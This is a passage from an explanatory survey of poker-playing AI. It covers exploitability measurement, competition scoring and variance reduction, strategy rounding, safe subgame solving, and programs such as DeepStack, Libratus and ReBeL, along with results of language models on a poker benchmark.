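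*PokaiTrainer* (2026) adapts local best response to competitive Pokémon, where players choose moves simultaneously. One version of its program broke even against a fixed set of opponents, but a local best response still exploited it in 256-game tests. The local best response used the program's own estimates of the value of each pair of moves, so it could reveal a badly chosen mixture of moves but not errors in those estimates.

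In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained attackers against Solly, a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. In a small two-player version, Solly won 48 of 100 hands against expert humans, while a trained attacker won 56% of 1,000 hands against Solly. In the three-player version, attackers won about 1 unit per round from an early version of Solly and about 0.25 from later versions. Dewey and colleagues call these figures lower bounds on Solly's exploitability. With three players, even an exact figure wouldn't provide the safety guarantee that low exploitability gives in a two-player zero-sum game.

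Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, extended exact exploitability measurement to five larger games with between 6 and 27 million information sets, including forms of tic-tac-toe and Hex with hidden moves. Each calculation takes 30 to 90 seconds on ordinary hardware, because the program generates payoffs as it needs them instead of storing them. They argue that a program can do well in tiny games such as Leduc hold'em by getting a few hundred decisions exactly right, whereas in a large game it must play sensibly in situations it has never seen. Over 7,000 training runs, standard reinforcement learning methods did at least as well as neural-network methods built on CFR or on repeated best responses. The result covers only five games and one CFR-based method, but it contradicts the belief, based partly on match results,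 that the latter methods are better.

An exact calculation can also serve as a safety check during play. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, describe a program that departs from equilibrium to exploit weak opponents. Before using a new strategy, the program computes a full best response to it and rejects the strategy if it could lose more than a set limit. The check holds even if the program's model of its opponent is wrong. In Leduc hold'em, the strategies it played were exploitable for no more than about 0.15 chips per hand, while a simpler mixture based on the same opponent model was exploitable for 2.04. The guarantee depends on searching the whole game tree, so Li and Huang tested it only on Liar's Dice and two versions of Leduc hold'em.

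Researchers who train new programs for full hold'em often still rely on matches to evaluate them. *BluffJAX* (2026), a collection of games for testing learning algorithms, reports exploitability for Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em, but for Texas hold'em it gives only match results against a trained copy of ReBeL.

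## What did being judged by matches change about the methods?

In the 2006 bankroll tournament, BluffBot beat Monash BPP by 527 mbb/g, Monash BPP beat Teddy by 1,168, and Teddy beat BluffBot by 190. Luck can't explain this cycle, because each margin is more than six times the standard deviation Littman and Zinkevich give for it. Exploitability ranks all strategies on a single scale, and no ranking of the three programs agrees with all three matches. An exact equilibrium can't lose to anyone on average, but the result of a match between two imperfect programs depends mostly on how their particular weaknesses interact.

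### What each scoring rule rewards

Under total bankroll scoring, a chip won from the weakest program counts as much as a chip won from the strongest. In the 2010 no-limit event, a very weak program called c4tw lost 8,669 mbb/g to Carnegie Mellon's Tartanian4, more than eleven times what it would have lost by folding every hand. Ganzfried, Sandholm and Waugh (2012), in *Strategy Purification and Thresholding*, report that Tartanian4 lost 220 mbb/g to Alberta's Hyperborean but still won the event. Winning another 220 mbb/g from c4tw, an increase of less than 3%, would have raised Tartanian4's total as much as breaking even against Hyperborean.

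The instant runoff removes programs like c4tw first, so by the end only results against strong programs count. In 2017, PokerBot5 came a close second by total bankroll, averaging 327 mbb/g to the winner's 330, but finished only fifth in the runoff. In the results Waugh published, it lost an average of 209 mbb/g to the four programs above it, so it must have won roughly 600 mbb/g from each of the other eight to reach its bankroll average. Slumbot, by contrast, lost only 107 mbb/g to the five programs that finished above it in the runoff, but came seventh by total bankroll, averaging just 34 mbb/g.

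Some teams entered different programs under the two rules.

### How many hands a result needs

Since one hand of limit hold'em has a standard deviation of about 5,000 mbb, the average over $n$ hands has a standard deviation of $5{,}000/\sqrt n$, and the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that. For a margin of 10 mbb/g,

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 5{,}000}{10}\right)^2 \approx 960{,}000.$$

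Even then, a program that really is 10 mbb/g better has only an even chance of a significant result, since its measured lead is as likely to fall below the 10 mbb/g needed for significance as above it. Raising that chance to 80% takes about two million hands.

Match results are much noisier in no-limit hold'em. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reports that DeepStack beat a group of professionals by 492 mbb/g over 44,852 hands, with a margin of error of 220. That implies a standard deviation of about 24 big blinds per hand. Reducing the margin to 10 mbb/g would therefore take about 22 million hands, and the top two programs of 2016 were only 12 mbb/g apart.

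Duplicate matches reduce the number of hands needed to compare two programs. If two identical programs that never randomize play a deal, then replay the same cards with the seats swapped, the second program wins in the replay whatever the first won originally. Each program's total is therefore zero, whatever the cards. Real programs differ from each other and choose some actions at random, so some luck remains.

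The 2006 results give a rough idea of how much duplicate play reduced the noise. Each match in the bankroll tournament consisted of twenty duplicate pairs, with 2,000 hands in each pair. If all 40,000 hands had been independent, with a standard deviation of 5 big blinds each, the average would have had a standard deviation of 25 mbb/g. The actual figure was 17 for Hyperborean against BluffBot, about what twice as many independent hands would have given, but 43 for Monash BPP against Teddy. Those two probably played larger pots, and they may also have played so differently that the same cards led to different hands.

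Matches need many different hands even when the players swap seats. The organizers found this in 2016, when identical cards in the extra matches invalidated the first runoff results. Waugh had generated 64-bit seeds, the numbers that determine how the computer shuffles, but the dealing program was written for 32-bit ones. Playing more of these matches averaged out the programs' random choices but not the luck of that one sequence of cards. Waugh estimated that the effective sample size was, in a sense, two. The organizers then changed the dealing program to report an error when given such seeds.

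### Subtracting the luck

AIVAT (action-informed value assessment tool) goes further than duplicate matches by estimating the luck in each event of a hand and subtracting it from the result. Suppose both players in Kuhn poker use the equilibrium strategies with $\gamma = 0$. Player one gets the 3 and checks, player two gets the 1 and bluffs, and player one calls and wins 2 units. The table shows player one's expected payoff as the hand proceeds. The correction for each event is the expected payoff before it minus the expected payoff after it.

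| Event | Value before | Value after | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player one gets the 3 and player two the 1 | −1/18 | 4/3 | −25/18 |
| Player two bluffs | 4/3 | 2 | −2/3 |
| Player one calls | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Adding the corrections to the 2 units that player one won gives 2 − 25/18 − 2/3 = −1/18, which is the value of the game. If player two had checked instead, player one would have won 1 unit, the second correction would have been +1/3, and the total would again have been −1/18. When the values and both strategies are known exactly, a single hand is enough to determine the value of the game.

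In hold'em, nobody knows the exact values, so AIVAT uses estimates. Let $p(o)$ be the probability of an outcome $o$ and $u(o)$ its estimated value. The correction after outcome $o$ is $\sum_{o'}p(o')u(o') - u(o)$, and its average is

$$\sum_o p(o)\Big[\sum_{o'}p(o')u(o') - u(o)\Big] = 0.$$

This holds for any estimates. Bad ones leave more luck in the result but don't favor either player. But the probabilities have to be correct. The evaluators know them for the cards and for a program whose strategy they have, but not for a human opponent, so they can't correct for the human's random choices.

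AIVAT also averages over the cards that a player whose strategy is known could have held. Suppose we know only player one's strategy, and player two holds the 2 and checks after player one's check. Player one could have had the 1 or the 3 and would have checked with either. Player two couldn't see that card, so would have checked either way. AIVAT therefore scores the hand as 0, the average of −1 and +1, whichever card player one really had.

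How much this helps depends on the estimates. Burch and colleagues first tested it on two copies of the same equilibrium strategy in Leduc hold'em, with accurate values and knowledge of only one side's strategy. The standard deviation fell from 3.5 chips per hand to 0.006. The same values were less suitable against an opponent that called or raised at random, and there the standard deviation fell from 5.8 to 1.4. In no-limit hold'em, with rough values from a small abstraction of the game, it fell from 26 big blinds to about 8, so a match needed about a tenth as many hands.

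In DeepStack's match against the professionals, AIVAT changed the estimate of DeepStack's win rate from 492 ± 220 to 486 ± 40 mbb/g. Burch and colleagues say the match would have needed 44 times as many hands to reach the same precision without AIVAT, although these two margins imply a factor of about 30. AIVAT also made results against individual players meaningful. One professional, Dmitry Lesnoy, finished 87 mbb/g ahead in chips, but the AIVAT estimate had DeepStack ahead by 411 ± 138 mbb/g.

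The value estimates must not depend on the hands they are used to correct. Kim and Sandholm (2026) demonstrated the problem in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, using 10,000 hands that the six-player program Pluribus had played against professionals. When they adjusted the estimates to make the corrected results vary as little as possible, every player appeared to win more than 2,000 mbb/g, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. Other adjustments made the same player appear to have won or to have lost, each with overwhelming statistical significance. They recommend choosing the estimates before looking at the data.

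Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *AV-AIVAT*, deal with the problem by fitting their estimates only to earlier hands. Checking the score repeatedly and stopping as soon as an ordinary confidence interval excludes zero can also produce a false result, so they use intervals that allow for continuous checking. In 71,439 pairs of no-limit hands played by language models, AIVAT reduced the variance by a median factor of 54.

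### Computing everything in advance

The competition limited the computing power a program could use during a match, but teams could use as much as they liked beforehand. This favored computing the whole strategy in advance. Gibson explains that Alberta's programs in 2012 took several days to compute. The team saved the finished strategy to disk, and during a match the program looked up each action in a table and played instantly.

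Such a program usually improved with a larger abstraction, but Waugh's *Strategy Grafting in Extensive Games* proposed a way to get a more detailed strategy without solving a larger game.

To compute a strategy for Tartanian7, Carnegie Mellon's 2014 no-limit program, Brown and colleagues ran CFR for 1,200 hours on 961 processor cores, more than a million core-hours. They sorted the 1,755 distinct flops into 60 groups and gave each group its own 16 cores and 500 buckets per round, for a total of 30,000 buckets per round. A large server with 512 gigabytes of memory had room for about 5,000. The abstraction had 66 billion information sets, six times as many as the server version.

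Brown and colleagues tested both versions against the two strongest programs of 2013, and the larger abstraction did better against each at every stage of the computation they tested. Tartanian7 then beat every opponent at the 2014 competition by a statistically significant margin. Its average margin was 479 mbb/g, but it beat the three closest opponents by only 20, 21 and 33. The comparison is good evidence that the extra computing power improved match results, but it doesn't show how much closer to equilibrium the program came, because nobody could measure that in no-limit hold'em.

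### Taking more from weak opponents

An equilibrium strategy wins less from weak programs than it could, and under total bankroll scoring that difference could decide the event. Alberta's group therefore used modified versions of CFR for its bankroll entries and changed the modifications from year to year.

The direct way to exploit an opponent is to record its hands, estimate its strategy, and compute a best response to the estimate. In *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*, Johanson (2007) calls the resulting strategies brittle, because they can lose to any opponent other than the one they target. A compromise is the restricted Nash response, an equilibrium strategy for a modified game in which the opponent must follow the estimated strategy with a fixed probability and can otherwise do anything.

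The rock-paper-scissors player from the earlier example favors rock, with a 40/30/30 strategy. If we assume that this player follows that strategy with probability 0.9, the restricted Nash response is to throw paper two thirds of the time and rock one third.

| Strategy | Wins from the 40/30/30 player | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0 | 0 |
| Paper a third of the time, equilibrium otherwise | 0.033 | 0.33 |
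| Restricted Nash response | 0.067 | 0.33 |
| Always paper | 0.1 | 1 |

The response wins twice as much as the simple mixture for the same risk because it leaves out scissors, the throw that does worst against this opponent, while keeping some rock to protect against a switch to scissors.

A fixed probability treats every part of the estimate as equally reliable, although a program may have seen some situations thousands of times and others never. Data-biased responses, which Johanson and Bowling introduced in 2009, set the probability separately at each information set according to how much data there is. Where there is no data, the opponent can play anything, so the strategy stays cautious.

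An entrant can also prepare several counter-strategies and choose among them during the match. Johanson's thesis describes such teams of strategies, and Alberta's 2012 entry in the limit bankroll event was such a portfolio. IEEE Spectrum reports that it won more from a few opponents, though it finished fourth.

The evidence that these methods won events is weak. Johanson credits the thesis work with winning an event in 2007, but that work also included an equilibrium strategy computed with CFR. Few entrants tried to adapt to their opponents. According to Ganzfried and colleagues, 15 of the 17 programs in the 2010 competition whose developers described them played a fixed strategy. A fixed strategy can't punish an opponent for departing from equilibrium, so exploitability figures overstate how risky such departures were at the competition.

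Researchers still work on exploiting weak opponents. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a neural network that takes the complete record of earlier hands against the same opponent as input. Against a set of weak, handwritten strategies in Leduc hold'em, it won about 1 big blind per hand, compared with 0.5 for a similar network trained only against versions of itself. In Kuhn poker the figures were 0.38 and 0.03. The network did no worse than before against equilibrium opponents, but this isn't strong evidence that it is hard to exploit, because an equilibrium opponent doesn't adapt to exploit its mistakes.

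### Rounding off the probabilities

Teams also found they could win more by changing a finished strategy just before playing it. Thresholding removes every action whose probability is below some cutoff and scales up the rest. Purification, the extreme case, always plays the most likely action and chooses at random only when there is a tie. If the computed strategy bets 51% of the time and checks 49%, the purified strategy always bets.

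The idea is that small probabilities are often errors. CFR may not have finished removing a bad action, or the action may look good only because of how the abstraction merges hands. Some rare actions protect the player from exploitation, but that protection matters less if opponents aren't trying to exploit anyone.

In Kuhn poker, purifying the equilibrium with $\gamma = 0$ removes all the calls and bluffs made with probability 1/3. The player loses nothing against an equilibrium opponent, because it was indifferent between the two actions in each case. But an opponent who notices can bluff freely, and exploitability rises from 0 to 1/6 of a unit per hand.

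Carnegie Mellon entered two versions of Tartanian4, both made from the same computed strategy, in the 2010 no-limit competition. The version in the runoff event used a threshold of 0.15 and came third, while the one in the bankroll event used purification and came first. The organizers played every program against every other, whichever event it had entered, so Ganzfried and colleagues could compare the two versions directly.

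| Opponent | Threshold of 0.15 (mbb/g) | Purified (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| c4tw, runoff version | 5,334 | 4,754 |
| c4tw, bankroll version | 8,431 | 8,669 |
| Hyperborean, runoff version | −248 | −122 |
| Hyperborean, bankroll version | −364 | −220 |
| PokerBotSLO | 108 | 159 |
| SartreNL | −42 | 13 |

The purified version did better against five of the six opponents, and beat the other version by 80 mbb/g when they played each other. It both lost less to strong opponents and won more from weaker ones, so it would probably have been the better choice for the runoff too.

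Purification also helped in smaller games. Ganzfried and colleagues computed 24 strategies from abstractions of Leduc hold'em and played them against an exact equilibrium. Purification improved 19 of them. The best strategy lost 0.044 small bets per hand without purification and 0.002 with it. Of the five strategies that got worse, four used the coarsest abstraction for the player's own cards and the fifth used it for the opponent's.

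The effect on exploitability varied. Ganzfried and colleagues measured it for two limit programs, one from Carnegie Mellon and one from Alberta, using the exact method of Johanson and colleagues.

| Rounding | GS6 (mbb/g) | Hyperborean (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 464 | 235 |
| Threshold of 0.05 | 326 | 244 |
| Threshold of 0.15 | 318 | 259 |
| Threshold of 0.25 | 335 | 278 |
| Purified | 350 | 437 |

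Every form of rounding made GS6 less exploitable and Hyperborean more exploitable. Ganzfried and colleagues suspect this is because GS6 used a coarser abstraction, so its small probabilities contained more errors to remove. Hyperborean's figure of 235 is much higher than the 135 that Johanson and colleagues found for the 2010 runoff entry, so the two figures may be for different versions of the program.

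By 2014, rounding had become more elaborate. A program with many bet sizes can split its betting probability so finely that no single bet is the most likely action. In an example from Brown and colleagues, a program folds 10% of the time, calls 25%, and divides the remaining 65% among four bet sizes, none with more than 20%. Purification would always call, although the strategy usually bets. Tartanian7 instead treated all bets as one action when choosing among folding, calling and betting, and if it chose to bet, it picked the most likely size. It also folded whenever the probability of folding was above 0.2, partly to reduce variance, since variance helps the weaker player.

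| Rounding | Against Hyperborean (mbb/g) | Against Slumbot (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 ± 32 | 10 ± 27 |
| Threshold of 0.15 | 35 ± 30 | 19 ± 25 |
| Purified | 55 ± 27 | 19 ± 22 |
| New method | 39 ± 26 | 103 ± 21 |

The new method did much better against Slumbot, but no better than purification against Hyperborean. Brown and colleagues had used these same two opponents to choose the cutoff of 0.2, which may have inflated its results. They acknowledge that all of these techniques can make a program more exploitable, and justify using the techniques by their success at the competition.

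### A benchmark with the competition's rules

The GTO Wizard Benchmark, which Provost and colleagues released in March 2026, keeps the competition's no-limit format, with stacks of 200 big blinds. Researchers connect their programs over the internet to play one fixed opponent, GTO Wizard AI, instead of a field of entrants. GTO Wizard AI computes its strategy during play, and in 2022 it beat Slumbot by 194 ± 41 mbb/g over 150,000 hands. The benchmark scores programs with AIVAT.

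Provost and colleagues used it to test language models, which received a description of each situation in words and had no calculators or other tools. Each model played 5,000 hands.

| Player | Chips won (mbb/g) | AIVAT score (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −263 | −160 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | +291 | −178 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +209 | −204 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −304 | −308 |
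| GPT-4 | −1,731 | −1,362 |
| Always fold | −631 | −646 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 finished ahead in chips only because they were lucky. The standard deviation is 24 big blinds per hand, so the average over 5,000 hands has a standard deviation of about 340 mbb/g. Playing more hands would have been expensive and slow, since GPT-5.4's 5,000 hands cost $1,915 and took 636 hours of running time.

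Provost and colleagues point out that the scores don't measure exploitability. Against an equilibrium strategy, a player loses by choosing actions that an equilibrium would never use, but not by choosing good actions in the wrong proportions, such as always throwing rock in rock-paper-scissors. GPT-5.3 makes a similar mistake before the flop, where it reraises only with its very best hands. An opponent who noticed could respond by folding everything except strong hands, but GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents. The models' exploitability is therefore probably much higher than their losses on the benchmark.

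*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) improved language models' scores with rules written by experienced poker players. The program classifies each situation, gives the model the relevant advice, and rules out actions that the experts consider unreasonable. GPT-5.5's loss fell from 132 to 57 mbb/g, Claude Opus 4.6's from 204 to 80, and Claude Opus 4.7's from 170 to 87. No solver runs during play, although the experts' rules draw on what they had learned from solvers.

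All three lost less to GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot did. Li, Wang and Huang conclude that the three outperform Slumbot, but results against a common opponent don't establish that. In 2006, for example, BluffBot did far better than Teddy against Monash BPP and then lost to Teddy. As of June 2026, GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard* stated that no language model had beaten its program.

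## What replaced the strategy computed in advance?

Carnegie Mellon's program Claudico, based on the 2014 champion Tartanian7, took more than a million core-hours to compute, according to Brown and Sandholm (2015), in *Claudico*. In the spring of 2015 it played heads-up no-limit hold'em for two weeks against Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Jason Les, four of the best players in the world. After 80,000 hands, the professionals were 732,713 chips ahead, or about 92 mbb/g. Spice and Watts (2015), in *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest*, called this a statistical tie because the lead fell just short of significance. It is still some evidence that the humans were better. According to The Robot Report, Li won 529,033 chips, Polk 213,671 and Kim 70,491, while Les lost 80,482.

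A strategy computed in advance has to cover every situation that could come up, so it can treat each one only coarsely. But in any one hand, the players reach only one river, with one pot and one set of public cards. The game from there on is small enough to solve in seconds while treating every private hand separately. Carnegie Mellon's programs had done some of their solving during play since GS2 in 2006, and Ganzfried and Sandholm later developed the idea as endgame solving.

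To solve the rest of a hand, a program needs to know how likely the opponent is to hold each possible pair of cards. These early programs assumed that the opponent had followed the precomputed strategy up to that point. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, call solving under this assumption unsafe subgame solving. A subgame in poker is everything that can follow a given sequence of bets and public cards, including all the hands the players might hold.

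### Why the rest of a hand can't be solved alone

Brown and Sandholm use a small game to show why a poker program, unlike a chess program, can't ignore how the game reached the current position. A fair coin lands, and only player one sees the result. Player one can sell the coin, for a gain of 0.50 if it landed heads or a loss of 0.50 if it landed tails. Otherwise player one plays, and player two guesses how the coin landed. Player one loses 1 if the guess is right and wins 1 if it is wrong.

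Suppose player two guesses heads with probability $q$. Playing then earns player one $1-2q$ with heads and $2q-1$ with tails. If $q$ is above 1/4, player one does best to sell heads and play tails, which earns an average of

$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12(2q-1)=q-\tfrac14.$$

If $q$ is below 1/4, player one does best to play heads and sell tails, which earns $1/4-q$. Player two must therefore guess heads exactly a quarter of the time to hold player one to zero.

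That number comes from the sale prices, even though they no longer affect either player's payoff once player one has chosen to play. The guessing part of the game doesn't explain it, because the coin is fair and the payoffs for right and wrong guesses are symmetrical. If tails were the valuable side, player two would have to guess heads three quarters of the time. The right strategy in a subgame therefore depends on what the opponent could have earned by not entering it.

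Suppose a program has computed a rough strategy for the whole game in advance, which Brown and Sandholm call a blueprint. In this blueprint, player one plays three quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. Player two guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time, and forfeits the remaining quarter of the time, which pays player one 1. Against this strategy, playing earns player one an average of 0 with heads and 0.50 with tails. Player one's best response is to sell with heads and play with tails, which earns 0.50 on average.

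Unsafe solving is meant to improve player two's guesses. Under the blueprint, a coin that player one plays is heads with probability (3/4)/(3/4 + 1/2) = 3/5, so player two's best reply is to guess heads every time. Player one can then sell the coin when it lands heads and play when it lands tails, winning every guess. This earns player one an average of 0.75, so solving the subgame has raised player two's worst-case loss from 0.5 to 0.75.

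A player who assumes that the opponent follows the blueprint can be exploited even if the blueprint is an equilibrium. *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium strategy is to throw each move a third of the time. Every reply to that strategy earns zero on average, so a player who assumes the opponent uses it may settle on always throwing rock, which a real opponent can beat by switching to paper.

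### Giving the opponent a way out

Safe solving changes the subgame before solving it. In re-solving, the version that Burch, Johanson and Bowling published in 2014, player one receives a coin and then chooses either to enter the subgame or to leave and receive what the best response to the blueprint would have earned there. In the example, leaving is worth 0 with heads and 0.50 with tails.

The program solves this modified game and uses only player two's strategy from the solution. Player two can always keep player one from earning more than the leaving payments by following the blueprint, so the new strategy must do at least as well for either side of the coin. Guessing heads every time no longer works, because player one would enter with tails and earn 1 instead of 0.50.

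If player two never forfeits, any $q$ between 1/2 and 3/4 satisfies both conditions, and so does the blueprint. Re-solving is therefore safe but may not improve on the blueprint. Its original purpose was to save memory, so it didn't need to. A program could throw away its strategy for a subgame, keep only the values at the subgame's start, and reconstruct an equally good strategy when it needed one.

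A 2016 method called maxmargin is designed to reduce the opponent's value with every hand and to make the smallest reduction as large as possible. With heads, player one's value falls from 0 to $1-2q$, a reduction of $2q-1$. With tails, it falls from 1/2 to $2q-1$, a reduction of $3/2-2q$. The smaller reduction is largest when the two are equal, at $q=5/8$.

Brown and Sandholm added the observation that some hands need less protection than others. In the blueprint, player one gives up 0.50 by playing heads instead of selling it. Playing heads could therefore earn up to 0.50 more without becoming better than selling, and player two can use that slack to defend better against tails. Adding 0.50 to the heads margin gives $2q-1/2$, which equals the tails margin at $q=1/2$. Similarly, in hold'em, a sound player immediately folds a starting hand of a seven and a two of different suits. An opponent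 who still has it on the turn has already made a mistake, so the program can concentrate on hands that the opponent is more likely to hold.

| Player two's method | Guesses heads | Player one's best average |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 50%, with 25% forfeits | 0.50 |
| Unsafe solving | 100% | 0.75 |
| Re-solving | 50% to 75%, or the blueprint | 0.25 to 0.50 |
| Maxmargin | 62.5% | 0.375 |
| Maxmargin with the extra slack | 50% | 0.25 |
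| Equilibrium | 25% | 0 |

Multiple subgames must share the slack. Suppose a public coin flip sends the players to one of two identical guessing games, and selling heads is worth 0.50 more to player one than playing it. If player two uses all the slack in one game, player one's value there can rise by 1, because the players reach that game only half the time. But if player two does this in both, playing heads earns player one 1 on average, which is more than selling it. A program that solves whichever subgame comes up is in effect solving all of them, so it has to limit the increase to 0.50 in each.

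### Estimates instead of guarantees

All these methods measure safety against the blueprint, which may be a poor strategy. If player two knew what each side of the coin is worth in equilibrium, the leaving payments would be 0.50 with heads and −0.50 with tails. The conditions $1-2q\le1/2$ and $2q-1\le-1/2$ then leave only $q=1/4$, the equilibrium strategy. Player two would need to know only the values beforehand, not the strategy.

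Good estimates of such values are easier to get than good strategies. In a two-round version of no-limit hold'em, Brown and Sandholm solved an abstraction 0.02% the size of the full game. An opponent could win 112 mbb/g from one of the resulting strategies, but the abstraction's estimate of what the second player should win was 35 mbb/g, close to the true figure of about 37. If every estimate is within Δ of the correct value, maxmargin gives a strategy at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best one obtainable by changing only the subgames. However, bad estimates could make the result worse than the blueprint.

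They measured exploitability exactly in this two-round game, with blueprints that grouped the 1,286,792 possible flop hands into different numbers of buckets. The method in the last row combines estimated values with the extra slack. It also treats each estimate as uncertain, so that the solver won't give up a large gain against one hand to avoid a tiny loss against another.

| Method (exploitability in mbb/g) | 200 buckets | 2,000 buckets | 30,000 buckets |
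|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | 284 | 165 | 41 |
| Unsafe solving | 66 | 38 | 397 |
| Re-solving | 180 | 102 | 23 |
| Maxmargin | 135 | 78 | 20 |
| Estimates, slack and uncertainty | 49 | 39 | 10 |

Unsafe solving did surprisingly well with the two coarser blueprints, which helps explain why programs kept using it. It did very badly with the best blueprint, and nothing about that blueprint indicated that it would. The strictly safe methods never made the strategy worse, but they missed much of the possible improvement.

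### Solving again after every unfamiliar bet

Subgame solving also removes most of the need for bet translation, in which a program treats a bet missing from its blueprint as one the blueprint includes. When the opponent makes such a bet, the program can instead build a new subgame that starts with that exact bet. It repeats this if the opponent later makes another bet that was left out. Brown and Sandholm call this nested subgame solving.

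For each possible hand, the opponent's payoff for leaving is now the most they could have earned by choosing an action in the blueprint. If those values are accurate, the opponent gains nothing by making a bet that isn't in the blueprint. The blueprint therefore needs only a few good bet sizes.

In the test game, one player could bet half, three quarters or all of the pot, but the other player's strategy included only half-pot and pot-sized bets. With the pseudo-harmonic translation rule, that strategy was exploitable for 1,465 mbb/g. Nested solving reduced this to 119 mbb/g, and the unsafe version of nested solving reduced it to 148. Most of the gain therefore came from computing a response to the actual bet, and much less came from the safety conditions.

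### DeepStack: a neural network at the end of the search

A program can search to the end of the hand on the river, but on the flop the remaining game is far too large, so the program has to stop early and estimate the value of the positions it has reached. Chess programs do this too, but the value of a poker position depends on what the players believe about each other's hands. Zarick and colleagues describe a player with the second-strongest possible hand whose opponent holds the third-strongest. The player should do well if they believe the opponent's hand is weak, but may fold and lose money if they believe it is stronger than their own.

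DeepStack, which the Alberta group and its collaborators in Prague finished in 2016, estimates these values with a neural network. The network receives the public cards, the size of the pot, and the probability of each player holding each kind of hand, and returns a value for each kind of hand for each player. To keep the network manageable, DeepStack groups the hands into 1,000 buckets, so the network has 2,001 inputs, 1,000 for each player and one for the pot. It has seven hidden layers of 500 units, followed by a step that forces the two players' average values to sum to zero.

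At each of its decisions, DeepStack re-solves the game from that point, a method called continual re-solving. To define the modified subgame, it needs only two lists: its own probability of holding each hand and the value of each hand to the opponent. After acting, it discards the rest of the strategy and updates both lists, so it never has to store a strategy for the whole game. In the first two rounds, the search stops early and the network supplies the values. From the turn onward, DeepStack searches to the end of the hand, using buckets for the river when it is still on the turn.

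DeepStack beat professionals over the internet by 492 mbb/g. Brown and Sandholm, who built a rival program, point out that these players didn't specialize in the heads-up game, and that nobody had shown that DeepStack could beat the best earlier programs.

Zarick and colleagues rebuilt DeepStack. Their version's networks had lower errors than the original's on the flop and turn, but the program lost to Slumbot by 63 mbb/g over 150,000 hands, with a standard error of 40. They call this margin considerable, but it isn't statistically significant. The same version won 536 mbb/g against a local best response that could only fold or call, while earlier programs had lost at least 400 mbb/g to such an opponent. Beating local best response evidently didn't guarantee good results against a strong program.

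Supremus kept DeepStack's basic design and improved almost everything else. It used a faster variant of CFR on a graphics processor, ran more iterations, considered more actions, and trained its networks on far more data. In every round but the last, it searched only to the end of the current round, which left more room for different bets. Supremus beat Slumbot by a very large margin. DeepStack's approach was sound but needed much more computation than the original program used.

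### Libratus: a blueprint with repairs

Carnegie Mellon's Libratus kept the precomputed strategy but relied on it mainly in the early rounds. Brown and Sandholm describe the program's three parts in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*.

Libratus computed its blueprint by running Monte Carlo CFR on an abstraction. The abstraction kept every hand distinct before and on the flop, but merged 55 million kinds of hand on the turn into 2.5 million buckets and 2.4 billion on the river into 1.25 million. The solver usually skipped actions with very negative regret, which made it about three times faster. Skipping also helped with imperfect recall. All the situations in a bucket share one strategy, so those that good players never reach can make it worse, but they stop influencing it once the solver stops visiting them.

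Once a hand reached the turn, or earlier if the remaining game was small enough, Libratus used nested subgame solving to the end of the hand, running CFR+ without merging any hands. It used the blueprint's rough strategy for those rounds only to estimate what each hand was worth. Libratus also changed its bet sizes from hand to hand, so its opponents had to keep adapting.

In the first two rounds, Libratus usually followed the blueprint and still rounded unfamiliar bets to nearby ones. To reduce the resulting errors, it reviewed the opponents' first-round bets after each day's play, selected sizes that they used often and that were far from any in the blueprint, and computed responses to them overnight. By morning, it could add the responses that had converged well enough. Libratus used the professionals' bets to choose which sizes to add, but the responses it computed were mostly equilibrium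 strategies that would work against anyone, not strategies based on a model of the opponents' mistakes.

In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, four specialists in heads-up no-limit hold'em. The players shared $200,000 in prize money. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and the other $120,000 depended on how much better each did than the worst performer, which gave them all a reason to play seriously. Libratus finished 1,766,250 chips ahead, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. That is 147 mbb/g, with a p-value of 0.0002 assuming the hands are independent. Libratus also beat each player individually.

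Matches against Baby Tartanian8, the 2016 champion, show which part of the program mattered most.

| Version of Libratus | Result against Baby Tartanian8 (mbb/g) |
|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | −8 ± 15 |
| Blueprint with unlikely actions removed | 18 ± 21 |
| Subgame solving with Baby Tartanian8's bet sizes | 59 ± 28 |
| Full subgame solving | 63 ± 28 |

The blueprint was no better than the previous year's champion, and subgame solving accounted for most of the improvement. The extra bet sizes in the full version made little difference in these tests, but they probably mattered more against people, who could look for sizes that the program handled badly. The tests did not include the overnight repairs, so their contribution to the match is unknown.

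### Beyond poker-specific search

DeepStack learned its value networks from random poker situations solved beforehand. ReBeL, which Brown and colleagues at Facebook published in 2020, learns its value network by playing against itself. It combines the public information and the probability of every hand each player might hold into a single position called a public belief state. It solves a subgame with CFR, trains the network on the resulting values, then moves to a position at the edge of that subgame and repeats. AlphaZero learned chess and Go through a similar cycle of search and training, which ReBeL extends to games with hidden information, provided that a program can list the possible hidden states.

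Student of Games, from a DeepMind group, uses one algorithm for games with and without hidden information. It gradually extends the tree along promising lines, instead of searching to a fixed depth, and runs CFR on the part it has built. The group tested it on chess, Go, no-limit hold'em and Scotland Yard, a board game about a hidden fugitive. It beat Slumbot at hold'em, but was weaker at chess and Go than programs designed for games without hidden information.

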